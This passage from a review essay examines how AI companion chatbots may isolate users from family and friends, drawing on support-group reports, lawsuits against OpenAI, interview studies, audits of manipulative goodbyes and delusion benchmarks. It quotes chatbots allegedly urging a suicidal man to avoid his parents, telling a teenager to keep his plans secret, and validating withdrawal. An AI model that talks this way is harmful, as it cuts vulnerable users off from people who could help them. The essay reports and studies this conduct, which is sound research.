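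The user who asked about AI sentience was not isolated the way many of Lofland and Stark's converts were. Friends had given the user reasons for doubt, and the user took those reasons seriously enough to repeat them to the chatbot, which could then answer them when the friends weren't there.

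## What users, families and court filings report

Conversation records rarely show what happened to a user's relationships after the chat ended. Users and their relatives can describe this, but they choose whether to come forward, and those with the worst experiences have the most reason to do so.

### Reports to a support group

The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, used an online form to collect reports from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports, sent between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Most were about ChatGPT. Two clinicians read each report, and they found delusions in 55.1% of the reports, isolation in 56.8% and the breakdown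 of a relationship in 33.0%.

These figures can't show how often chatbots isolate people, because everyone who filled in the form was reporting harm. Nobody checked the accounts or confirmed a diagnosis. The clinicians judged from short descriptions, and they agreed about delusions in only 71% of reports before a third colleague settled their disagreements.

Isolation appeared in 84.4% of the reports by relatives and others but in only 30.5% of those by users. This difference may partly reflect the different forms the two groups filled in. Both forms listed isolation among the harms that people could tick, but only the relatives' form also asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that users don't notice their own withdrawal.

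| Reported | By users | By relatives and others | What the forms asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | Both had a box to tick; the relatives' form also had a direct question |
| Divorce | 0% | 12.2% | Both had the same box to tick |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | Neither had a box for it, apart from divorce |
| Belief that AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | Only the relatives' form asked whether the person had expressed this |
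| Use for companionship | 31.6% | 7.8% | Only the users' form asked what the chatbot was for |

In the last row, relatives mentioned companionship far less often than users did, probably because their form had no question about it.

But the wording can't explain the whole gap. Both forms had the same box for divorce, yet 11 reports from relatives described a divorce and none from users did. The relatives were probably describing more severe cases, since a wife is more likely to look for a support group once her husband has stopped speaking to her. Nobody matched users' reports with relatives' reports about the same person, so the gap doesn't show that users underestimate their own isolation.

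Some of these people may also have been isolated before they used a chatbot. Companionship was the most common reason for use, and Morrin and colleagues thought this fit the amount of isolation reported.

Only 8.1% of the reports described a romantic attachment to the chatbot, while more than half described delusions, most often about AI consciousness. In these severe cases, isolation therefore accompanied a new belief much more often than it accompanied a romance, and this pattern looks more like conversion than dyadic withdrawal. But people who develop delusions often withdraw from others even without a chatbot, so the illness could explain the isolation.

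### What the lawsuits allege about families

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Lawyers filed seven more suits on 6 November on behalf of other users or their families. In a petition to have one court handle all the cases, they argued that ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner, sycophancy and constant availability could replace human relationships. The families' descriptions of the conversations are allegations, and they rely on excerpts that one side chose.

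One of the November suits concerns Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. Landymore's *ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family* reports that Shamblin's parents allege he had already stopped answering their calls because he was worried about finding a job. When he felt guilty about not calling his mother on her birthday, ChatGPT allegedly wrote, "you don't owe anyone your presence just because a calendar said 'birthday'". His parents later learned that he had not left home for days and asked for someone to check on him. ChatGPT allegedly called this "violating" and encouraged him not to reply to them.

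By his family's own account, Shamblin began to withdraw before ChatGPT encouraged him to. But his guilt shows that his mother still had some influence over him, and if the excerpts are fair, ChatGPT helped him set that guilt aside. It then turned his parents' attempt to help into a reason to avoid them, much as the soldier in Oklahoma had reinterpreted his mother's letter.

In the Raine case, the boy, Adam, raised the complaint himself. Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes him telling ChatGPT that his brother "isn't friends with me, he's friends with what I show him." ChatGPT replied that the brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend. ChatGPT was mostly repeating Adam's own idea with approval, while presenting itself as the better friend.

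In a later and more troubling exchange, Adam wrote that he hoped someone would discover what he was planning and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly advised him not to let that happen, adding, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you". The German immigrant had chosen to keep his new faith from his mother, but Adam wanted his family to find out, and ChatGPT allegedly persuaded him to keep his plans secret.

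OpenAI denies responsibility. Tuquero reports that the company said the excerpts need more context, that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both sides' descriptions could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend talking to a parent in one message and claim to know the user better than the parent does in another. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't tell how often each kind of message appeared.

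The technology news site 404 Media published a much gentler exchange from the case of another man who died, Austin Gordon. He told ChatGPT that he wanted to get back together with his former girlfriend, though it was probably a bad idea. ChatGPT replied that it was a bad idea for now and that he could keep talking to it, "no matter what you do". Many friends would have given the same advice about the girlfriend, but they could not have promised to listen for as long as he wanted, and they might have suggested going out instead.

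The lawyers' summaries of these suits describe delusions, suicidal thoughts and deaths, and lost friendships are not the main injury in any of them. The summary for Hannah Madden, who is 32, lists delusions and suicidal thoughts but does not mention her family. The plaintiffs cite isolation mostly to explain how those harms came about, so they have little reason to describe relationships that survived.

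The courts have so far dealt with procedure and have not decided whether the allegations are true. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought 12 cases together in February, including Raine's, Shamblin's and Madden's. In August a judge approved the team of lawyers that will lead the cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

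*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October, which the lawyers expect to join the others. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day. They mainly accuse it of making false claims about safety, but also argue that it used sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

### "Love-bombing" and the research on conversion

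Amanda Montell, a linguist who studies the language of cults, has compared ChatGPT's replies to Shamblin with the "love-bombing" of cult leaders, who shower newcomers with affection. Landymore quotes her as saying that these leaders want to seem like "the one and only answer" to a person's problems.

Conversion research supports part of this comparison. Bonds with members mattered, and the Unification Church's workshops were known for their "bogus affection". But most of Barker's workshop guests did not join, even after a whole weekend surrounded by affection from strangers. Many of the converts whom Lofland and Stark described already had a friend in the group, so they did not need a sudden display of love. Very strong warmth may even be counterproductive, as it was in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

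The allegations in the lawsuits match a religious group's claim to be the only answer more closely than they match its affection, although ChatGPT had no group of followers for Shamblin to join.

Montell also described a user and a chatbot drawing each other into a shared delusion, which isolates the user because "no one else in the world can understand that new version of reality". A new member of the Unification Church could discuss the coming end of the world over dinner with people who expected it too. Someone who has worked out a private theory of the universe with ChatGPT has nobody else who shares it, and may find every conversation with friends frustrating. That frustration could drive the user away from people even if the chatbot never criticised them.

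### Young adults in relationships with chatbots

Most people with an AI partner never go to court or contact a support group. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 with a current or past AI partner, and most saw the relationship's effects as positive overall. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, interviewed 13 people, mostly older, who had formed relationships with general-purpose assistants, surveyed 43 people, and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum. Both teams recruited largely through online communities for users of AI companions, so they probably missed people who tried a companion briefly and lost interest.

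Many of these users had problems with other people before they started using the chatbot. Most of the young adults lacked supportive family relationships. One woman turned to Character.AI while she was lonely at university and her boyfriend was thinking of leaving her. About half of Lee and colleagues' interviewees described past trauma. None of the 13 had been looking for romance, and several had started by using the chatbot for a job application or a piece of writing.

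One 21-year-old said she began confiding in a Replika character while she was worried about an exam. She soon gave up video games and calls with her friends, and spent her nights texting it until she fell asleep. But the character also kept telling her that she was funny and should talk to people. She did so when she started college, and she credits the character with helping her make many good friends. She eventually ended her romance with it because she wanted someone to do things with.

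She would have looked clearly isolated if researchers had surveyed her that summer, but like a success a few months later. Her withdrawal was temporary, like that of the young German couples. She may be giving the chatbot too much credit, since starting college brings most people new friends.

For others, the relationship made people seem less appealing. A 23-year-old woman said her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim of that". A 20-year-old said she could accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family because she had already experienced an ideal relationship with her chatbot.

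A 19-year-old man treated Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as "the perfect model" and said that comparing people with it helped him notice their faults. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that sycophantic chatbots lower people's satisfaction with their friends through this kind of comparison. He judged everyone he met against the chatbot, which is closer to a new outlook than simply preferring its company would be.

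A single person could also experience mixed effects. The woman who turned to Character.AI at university said she had learned from it to stay calm when people lashed out at her. But she also found it harder to comfort others, because she had become used to receiving sympathy without having to give any.

### Secrecy and the reactions of friends and partners

Several of the young adults hid their relationships with chatbots. A 24-year-old man said the worst part was that "you can't tell anyone", because people would think he was crazy. He had once confided in a human girlfriend, who told a friend, and the story spread through his whole circle. The chatbot seemed safer because nobody he knew would hear what he told it. Secrecy like this keeps friends from objecting, but his started after his girlfriend broke his trust, not because of anything the chatbot wrote.

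Another participant, aged 20, had artist friends who strongly opposed AI. He told them he didn't use it, but he hated "living a lie". He stopped using his companion because he felt ashamed, then went back because he was lonely. Unlike a convert, who would have found a way to dismiss his friends' criticism, he took it seriously enough to feel guilty, and he kept both the friends and the chatbot. His family encouraged him to use the chatbot when he was having an autistic meltdown, and he would return to the living room about 20 minutes later feeling better.

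Some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees had human partners, nearly all of whom knew about the chatbot. One person's wife didn't mind and liked how happy it made her spouse. Another couple included the companion in some intimate moments. But one interviewee told their adult children that they used AI only for business, because the children might see the romance as a problem.

The hardest case for a simple account of outside influence is a participant whose husband asked for the AI relationship to stop. The participant refused, saying this love was of a different kind and "doesn't take away from you". The same person attributed leaving a religion partly to the companion's influence. In Lofland and Stark's study, the student whose wife was uneasy about the Unification Church gave up the group rather than the marriage. This participant kept both the companion and the husband. He was close by,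 fully informed and still loved, but his objection did not end the AI relationship. Lee and colleagues did not interview him, so this is only the participant's account.

People in the survey rated their social circle as less influential in the AI relationship than the companion, the AI company or online communities. Friends' opinions may have come to matter less, or many friends may not have known about the relationship.

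### Online communities as a possible group

People who use a chatbot alone can find fellow users on a forum. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the Reddit forum that Lee and colleagues analysed, has more than 75,000 members, who compare experiences, share pictures and explain to one another how to restore a companion's personality after an update. Interviewees said such communities made them feel less alone.

Outsiders mock these communities, and some interviewees had moved to private or invitation-only forums to avoid harassment. Mockery could lead members to believe that only other members will understand them, and so weaken their ties to outsiders. Stigma may have had the same effect in Greil and Rudy's groups. But unlike those groups, the forums do not require members to adopt a new way of life.

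The forums also lack a common doctrine. One interviewee described two camps, one that sees a companion as only a machine and one that thinks there may be "a little bit more". People who suggest on Reddit that chatbots are developing minds often meet hostility, including advice to "go touch grass". Lee and colleagues dropped some survey questions from the versions they shared on two forums because of concerns that the questions implied AI was conscious. Unlike religious movements, which spread their central beliefs, these communities seem to discourage the belief that would most resemble a doctrine, that chatbots have minds.

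Members don't share a leader either, since each person is attached to a different companion. The forum helps them maintain a bond they formed elsewhere. In the Unification Church, the bond was hard to separate from the group, because loving a member usually meant spending time with the others.

Stranger ideas can develop without any community. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a woman named Small who used ChatGPT for her writing projects. It named itself Solara, told her that she was living in "spiral time", and described her past lives. She insists that she never asked for any of this. She repeatedly asked it whether its claims were true, and it always said they were. Soon she was talking to it for more than 10 hours a day.

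Small believes in past lives. If she already believed in them before she met Solara, her experience was probably closer to alternation, a change within an existing outlook, than to full conversion. She also wasn't trying to escape from people. Although nobody came, she went to a beach to meet the soulmate ChatGPT had promised her.

She later joined an online support group for people who have had such experiences, which she calls spirals. CBS News reports that this group and another for friends and relatives together have over 300 members. The five people CBS interviewed said they had lost time, money and relationships because of their spirals. A group like this can do for a chatbot user what the doubtful spiritualist did for the researcher in Smith and Stewart's study, because someone who has believed the same kind of thing is harder to dismiss than a worried sister who has not.

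### Whether users talk like converts

Snow and Machalek's four signs of a convert can be applied to what these users say about themselves. Neither interview team was looking for the signs, so they may have missed some, but a few patterns are clear.

Users sometimes reinterpret their past. One interviewee, a practising family therapist, called her AI relationship "the most healing one" of her life. Three others told Lee and colleagues that AI had helped them recognise or understand their autism or ADHD. This can greatly change a person's identity, because years of failed friendships may suddenly seem to have a different cause. But the new explanation may be correct, and it could make friendships easier rather than replace them.

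Users come closest to a single explanation for everything when they blame the company. When companions became colder after updates, users described them as "censored" or "lobotomized". Chen and Hiniker found that most participants blamed companies or regulators for bad experiences rather than the companion. One woman's Claude had told her that if a Claude ever became cold, she should answer, "You're not my Claude."

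Miss Lee had prepared her followers for rejection in much the same way. But when Claude did become colder, the woman argued with it and asked whether it was being dishonest, rather than using the explanation she had been given. Even people who blame the company for every change in a companion don't seem to apply that explanation to their families or the rest of the world.

These users constantly compare AI and human relationships, whereas committed converts reject comparisons between their outlook and others. Some users enjoyed playful banter because it made the two kinds of relationship feel alike. When other people explained a companion's behaviour as patterns learned from data, one interviewee replied that you could "distill a human into a pattern of behaviours" too.

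Companion users also rarely act as converts in every part of life. The American Buddhists were supposed to represent their movement at work and at home, while many companion users hide their relationships from the people closest to them. A few are open about their relationships, including some who run TikTok accounts about their companions and one interviewee who asked Lee and colleagues to print her full legal name. Because users expect ridicule, we can infer little from their silence about how important the relationship is to them.

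Some beliefs did change profoundly. Four of the 16 young adults thought they might share a reality with their companion in this life or after death. One man regarded his companion as a god and told her, "when I die, I'll go to you." Another, cycling home in tears, heard a noise and wondered whether his companion had entered the real world to look for him. He later called this a fixation. These beliefs developed without a congregation. But only the first man seems to have made the chatbot part of a lasting view of the universe, and the questions he had been asking it about death and consciousness had occupied him since childhood.

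### When a companion changes or disappears

If a companion has become part of someone's identity, losing it should be very painful. Many Replika users were distressed in 2023 when the company removed erotic roleplay. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many people's companions, with GPT-5 with little warning. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back as an option because people missed it.

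Lee and colleagues measured the emotional tone of posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI before and after the change. Posts had been growing slightly more positive over time. After the change, their tone dropped little at first but then grew slightly more negative. Posts sharing creative prompts and images declined sharply. Reactions to model changes and advice on coping with them made up a third of the discussions analysed. One survey respondent said the new restrictions had taken away their ability to manage their own emotions. Others preferred GPT-5, including one who was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

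Conflict over updates predates GPT-5. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) analysed 3,383 Reddit posts by people describing their own romantic or sexual relationships with AI. Between 2017 and 2025, the discussion shifted from intimacy towards technical problems, company rules and real-life consequences. The data end five days after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so that event can't explain most of the shift. However, forum users may write more when something has gone wrong.

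Most of the users Lee and colleagues studied stayed with their companions after an update. They saved descriptions of the companion's personality and memories, used agreed phrases to bring back its old manner, or moved it to another company's chatbot. One user kept the companion's description of itself, to remind it who it was if necessary.

Someone with a conversion-like attachment would probably do this, but a person who is simply in love would also try to save the relationship. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether users saw more of their friends while the companion was gone. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues measured this.

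Seven of the 16 young adults had broken up with an AI companion, and five of those seven went back. One woman couldn't stay away for more than a few days because she had nobody to tell when she came across something fun or good to eat. She compared the relationship to taking drugs. A 24-year-old man returned after about a year because he was lonely, and thought he would need his companions less if he had a more active social life.

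A 20-year-old woman started using Character.AI after breaking up with a human partner, and gradually used it less as she spent more time with her friends. About two months later she deleted the app because she no longer needed the distraction. Pitchford and colleagues noted that members of religious groups sometimes leave for the same reason.

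## Design features and rules that strengthen or interrupt the process

Some users leave a companion once they have more people in their lives. Companies can make leaving easier or harder through the chatbot's design, and governments have begun to regulate some of those design choices. The table lists the main features by the step of the process they affect.

| Step | Feature | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
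| Bond | Claims of feeling or sentience | Tested on people, but only together with other kinds of warmth |
| Bond | Memory of earlier conversations | Tested on people for up to four weeks |
| Bond | Paid relationship levels | In use; effect on relationships unknown |
| Contact | Pleas to stay when the user says goodbye | Tested on people |
| Contact | Unprompted messages | In use; effect on relationships unknown |
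| Contact | Break reminders | Required in some places; effect on relationships unknown |
| Outside ties | Criticism of other people | Tested mostly on models |
| Outside ties | Considering the absent person's side | Tested on people, but not separately from disagreement |
| Outside ties | Suggesting a particular friend to call | Proposed; general referrals tested on models |
| Leaving | Gradual endings | Proposed |
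| Leaving | Export or deletion | In use; effect on relationships unknown |

### Features that build the bond

The warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences, joked, and showed interest in the user, and people grew more attached to them. Because the chatbots combined these behaviors, the trial can't show how much attachment would remain if a company removed only the expressions of feeling.

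Companies can at least train a chatbot not to make such claims. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a test, *INTIMA*, from 53 Reddit posts about relationships with AI. They sent 368 invented messages to four models and had another model rate the replies. When told it was the only one who truly understood the user, Google's Gemma 3 replied that this "brightens my day". Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users expressed love or friendship. All four models explained their technical limits when told that they were "growing".

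All four chatbots reinforced companionship more often than they set boundaries. This may overstate the problem, because the test counts some follow-up questions as a strategy for retaining users. Asking how a job interview went is friendly, and most people would want a chatbot to do it.

The evidence that memory causes attachment is weaker. Shi and colleagues propose a legal cap on how much a chatbot remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, because they expect memory to speed up attachment. In the two trials that varied memory, it made little or no difference to how close people felt, though neither trial lasted longer than four weeks. A cap would also mean that someone whose mother has died would have to explain this again in each conversation, and a chatbot that had forgotten Helen's brother could not suggest that she ring him.

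Replika has charged for some types of relationship, such as partner or spouse. Payment might deepen a user's bond with the companion, just as investing money and labour commits members to a communal group, because someone who has paid for a year has a reason to continue the relationship. The price might also deter people who are only curious. None of the trials described so far varied the price.

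### Pleas to stay

When users say goodbye, many companion apps urge them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three collections. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, so the users who have become most involved also give the app the most chances to keep them from leaving.

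The researchers then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classed 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps as emotionally manipulative. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

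Flourish's result suggests that a companion can work without these messages. The audit can't show how the apps respond to established users, because every conversation began with a new account or a fresh chat. It does show that pleas to stay can appear within minutes, before much of a relationship has formed.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how manipulative replies to a goodbye affect people. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

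| Jessie's reply | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to exist solely for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

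All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The researchers describe the increase as up to 14-fold, but even the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half. People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Some were curious about what Jessie wanted to tell them, and others wrote back in anger. In 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. After the chatbot wrote that it had grabbed them by the arm, one user offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

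People stayed for the shortest time when the chatbot claimed to exist solely for them, even though this claim sounds most like the jealous companion that critics fear. In another experiment, needy and coercive messages most increased people's desire to give up the app. These results count against the idea that a chatbot can isolate people simply by begging them to stay.

However, these people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Guilt played no detectable part in keeping them in the chat, and the researchers note that guilt typically arises in relationships that are already close. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may find the same message much harder to ignore. Even then, if the user reads every evening that going out to dinner hurts someone, that message would matter more than the extra minute spent chatting.

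China's draft rules addressed such replies. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the rules required a service to stop promptly when a user asked to leave using a button or keyword.

### Unprompted messages and break reminders

An app can also start the conversation. An evening notification reaches people who weren't thinking about the chatbot, including some who were about to ring a friend. Everyone in the farewell experiment already had the chatbot open, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of notifications. But curiosity kept its participants talking longer than anything else did, and a notification that hints at news would also appeal to curiosity.

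Break reminders are meant to interrupt the process. China's new rules require one after two hours of continuous use, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Such a reminder might help someone like Small, who was talking to ChatGPT for more than ten hours a day.

A reminder that appears after two hours of continuous use limits long sessions, but it would miss most of the changes that researchers have measured. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, people became more willing to take personal problems to a chatbot after averaging just over five minutes a day, so hardly any of them would have seen the reminder. A person can also come to rely on a chatbot by talking for 20 minutes before breakfast, at lunch, on the train and in bed, without triggering the reminder.

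The reminder's wording may matter too. A suggestion to ring someone at least directs users towards other people, if they have someone to ring, whereas users told to take a break might spend it watching television.

### How a chatbot responds to complaints about other people

When Helen complains that her brother is controlling, a chatbot can agree, ask what he said, or ask whether he was worried about her. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies were less likely to address the other person's point of view, and people who received them were less willing to make up. Considering the absent person's side is therefore the best-supported change on the list. However, the experiments did not separate its effect from that of simply disagreeing with the user, and a chatbot can ask about Mark's reasons without telling Helen that she is wrong.

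Researchers have tested other responses mainly on models, using invented users. In the test by Kaffee and colleagues, replies that presented the chatbot as superior to people were the least common of the four kinds that reinforced companionship, and the rater usually judged them mild. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to point users towards other people when users expressed love or friendship. But it was among the least likely to set boundaries when users described troubles such as depression or grief, while OpenAI's o3-mini set more. A company that tested only one kind of message would therefore get a misleading picture of its model.

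Longer tests have found more serious failures. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripts in which a user slides into delusion over 12 messages. In one script, a lonely student falls in love with the chatbot, keeps it secret and begins to pull away from "toxic" relatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro called this kind of distance "a profound act of self-love". When the family found the chat logs, the chatbot described the family's behaviour as "a reflection of them". It then helped the student write a message to keep them away, and advised against explaining or defending the decision.

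The student called the relatives toxic first, so Gemini was agreeing with a complaint, as Claude usually was in the real conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. But Gemini also gave the student a way to dismiss whatever the family might say next. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 received the same script and challenged the student's false beliefs at every turn the researchers scored. In a different script, a user complained that friends and family were trying to end the romance, and Claude replied that "they're likely scared for you". A chatbot can therefore defend friends and family even when the user is already hostile to them.

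In another script, which closely resembles the religious movements, the user wants to found a commune based on ideas from the conversations and asks how leaders have kept members committed. GPT-5 listed love-bombing and pressure to cut outside ties as warning signs, and recommended encouraging friendships outside the commune. It still drafted an agreement under which members would pool their assets.

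An obvious weakness of these scripts is that the user's next line stays the same however good the reply was. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a model play the user and react to what the chatbot writes. It uses 30 characters created from 40 reported cases, in 4,200 conversations with six models. The table gives the results for one group of characters, who believe that their relationship with the chatbot is a genuine and exclusive romance. A score of 0 means that the model did not confirm the belief, and 2 means that it fully endorsed it. The last column covers the final part of the conversation, when the user is in danger.

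| Model | Average confirmation of the belief (0–2) | Replies in the dangerous phase that suggested outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.02 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 71% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.07 | 22% |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.09 | 13% |

The two commercial models did well, and the smaller open ones often did badly. One simulated student believed the chatbot was conscious, had not been to the dining hall in weeks, and was eating alone in the dark. Qwen3 replied, "That's not isolation. That's *intention*." A company can build a companion app on an open model, so GPT-5.5's good results don't guarantee that companion apps will do well.

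Aquilina and colleagues also examined when sympathy becomes harmful. In delusional conversations, models were less likely to suggest help the longer they had gone without challenging the user's beliefs. Going along with the user did not have this effect when users were distressed but not delusional. Emotional validation was associated with fewer suggestions of help in both kinds of conversation, but accepting the belief explained why delusional users fared worse. The chatbot can tell Helen that the call from Mark sounds upsetting without agreeing that he wants to control her.

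Adding this restraint afterwards is hard. Asking the open models to judge the user's distress before replying did not stop them from confirming delusions. Asking them to look for a delusion and plan a suitable reply did help, but OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, and the smaller Llama model flagged 62% of messages from users who were merely distressed. A worried user who accurately described a cruel husband could therefore receive a reply meant for someone who was delusional.

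A test that sends one message at a time also misses the effect of earlier conversation. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies to equally personal messages after different conversation histories. The replies differed depending on how much the user had already confided, especially in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of things. The difference often lasted for several turns after the user returned to small talk. A model that passes a test such as INTIMA might therefore behave differently with someone who has been confiding in it for an hour.

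All these tests measure what a chatbot writes. Simulated users have no real family or friends to withdraw from, so the tests can detect dangerous replies but can't measure how many real people would act on them.

### Suggesting someone to call

Shi and colleagues want chatbots to occasionally prompt users to share the same concern with a friend, relative or professional. Users could easily learn to ignore a general notice. A more personal prompt would use what the chatbot already knows about the user. If Helen mentions a dispute with her landlord, it could ask whether she has told her friend who knows about housing.

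The closest evidence from people is the experiment by Dunn and her colleagues, in which using AI to prepare for a difficult conversation made people more likely to have it. That result is encouraging because they went on to talk to a particular person. But they already had someone in mind, and the experiment did not test whether a chatbot can suggest someone to talk to.

Naming a friend has risks that a general referral doesn't. The friend might be the person the user is afraid of, or might have died since the user last mentioned them. The companion could avoid some of these mistakes by first asking who the user would trust with the problem.

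### Endings, export and deletion

Most friendships can fade without anyone deciding to end them. Knox and colleagues point out that an AI companion may last indefinitely, and that some users feel guilty about deleting one or leaving it idle. The companion can add to that guilt by saying it is hurt or afraid.

Designing an AI companion to die would probably be cruel. Children in the 1990s were distressed when their Tamagotchis, small digital pets, died of neglect. Some Tamagotchis had a happier ending, in which they grew up, found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could leave in a similarly positive way, but they have not tested this hypothesis on users.

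A gradual ending might suit people who want to leave and can't. But it would not have solved the loneliness that led some of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees to go back to their companions.

Chinese users now have the right to copy or delete their chat histories, Xinhua reports. Deletion helps people who want to end the relationship completely. Users have saved a companion's memories to rebuild it elsewhere, which prolongs the bond. But a saved copy might also make leaving easier for someone who feels that deletion would destroy a friend. It would also help a widower who wants to keep a year of conversations about his wife but no longer needs new ones.

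### The case against heavy intervention

Adults are free to give up their friends for a religion, a marriage or a sport, and football clubs don't have to warn their members every two hours. A man who would rather talk to an AI character than go to the pub can fairly say that the choice is his. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm chatbot also had no detectable effect on people's loneliness or social health, so the trial gives little support for restricting everyone.

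Knox and colleagues give a partial answer by distinguishing what people want now from what they want on reflection. Their example is a person who wants a cigarette and also wants to stop smoking. Some companion users are in this position, including those who told Claude that their reliance on it was a problem and then carried on. They might welcome a time limit they could set themselves. The argument is much weaker for users who are content, because someone else would have to decide what they ought to want.

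Restrictions are hardest to justify for people with nobody else. One of Yuan and colleagues' interviewees had followed a chatbot's advice to find more people to talk to but found no one, and taking away the chatbot would not have given that person a friend. The journalist Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, makes this objection to the new Chinese rules and urges policymakers to look for ways to support people who want comfort.

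Reminders can hurt as well. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar in Beijing, told Xinhua that systems should tell confused users, "This is a machine, not a real person." This may help someone who believes that a character is waiting for them in another world. But the users who grieved for Soulmate already knew it was an AI, so the reminder would have taught them nothing. A lonely person who has just described a miscarriage might read it as a rejection. It is unknown how often reminders help or hurt in these ways, and a rule that requires the same message for everyone makes no allowance for the difference.

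Zhao and colleagues' volunteers became less lonely without AI, but they had agreed to give it up and few of them used it as a companion. Their experience is weak evidence for taking a companion away from someone who loves it. These objections barely apply to changes that take nothing from the user, such as having the companion say an ordinary goodbye or ask what the brother meant.

### What companies and governments require

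Company policies and laws have focused on different steps. The table shows which step each one mainly addresses and whether it applies to assistants such as ChatGPT.

| Policy or law | Main steps | Does it cover general-purpose assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec and reliance tests | Bond and outside ties | Yes, for OpenAI's own models |
| Anthropic's guidance for Claude | Bond and outside ties | Yes, for Claude |
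| Character.AI's limits for minors | Bond | No |
| California's SB 243 | Bond and contact | Arguably, but not beyond doubt |
| New York's companion law | Contact | Doubtful for those sold mainly as work or research tools |
| China's rules | Bond, contact and leaving | Not if they count as task-oriented |

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on respecting users' real-world ties, under which models should avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. It also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

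These policies address users' ties to other people more directly than the laws do, and they apply to the assistants that most people use for companionship. But each company writes its own guidance, can change it, and largely decides how to check whether its models follow it. Written guidance also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The conversations in which Claude called partners toxic date from December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they aren't evidence of whether the constitution made a difference.

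In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. This prevents teenagers who give their real age from forming a bond with a character on that service, but it doesn't stop them from moving to another app or confiding in the chatbot that helps with their homework.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It also requires them to remind users a company knows are minors to take a break at least every three hours. Shi and colleagues observe that the law is aimed at harms within a single conversation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to tell users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and every three hours during long ones. Both laws also require a procedure for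 responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

A notice that a chatbot isn't human might weaken the bond for a user who believed it was, but many users who form bonds with chatbots already know they aren't human. The reminders required by the two laws also don't address what a chatbot writes about a user's family, so a service could comply with both laws and still agree with a user every evening that their sister is selfish.

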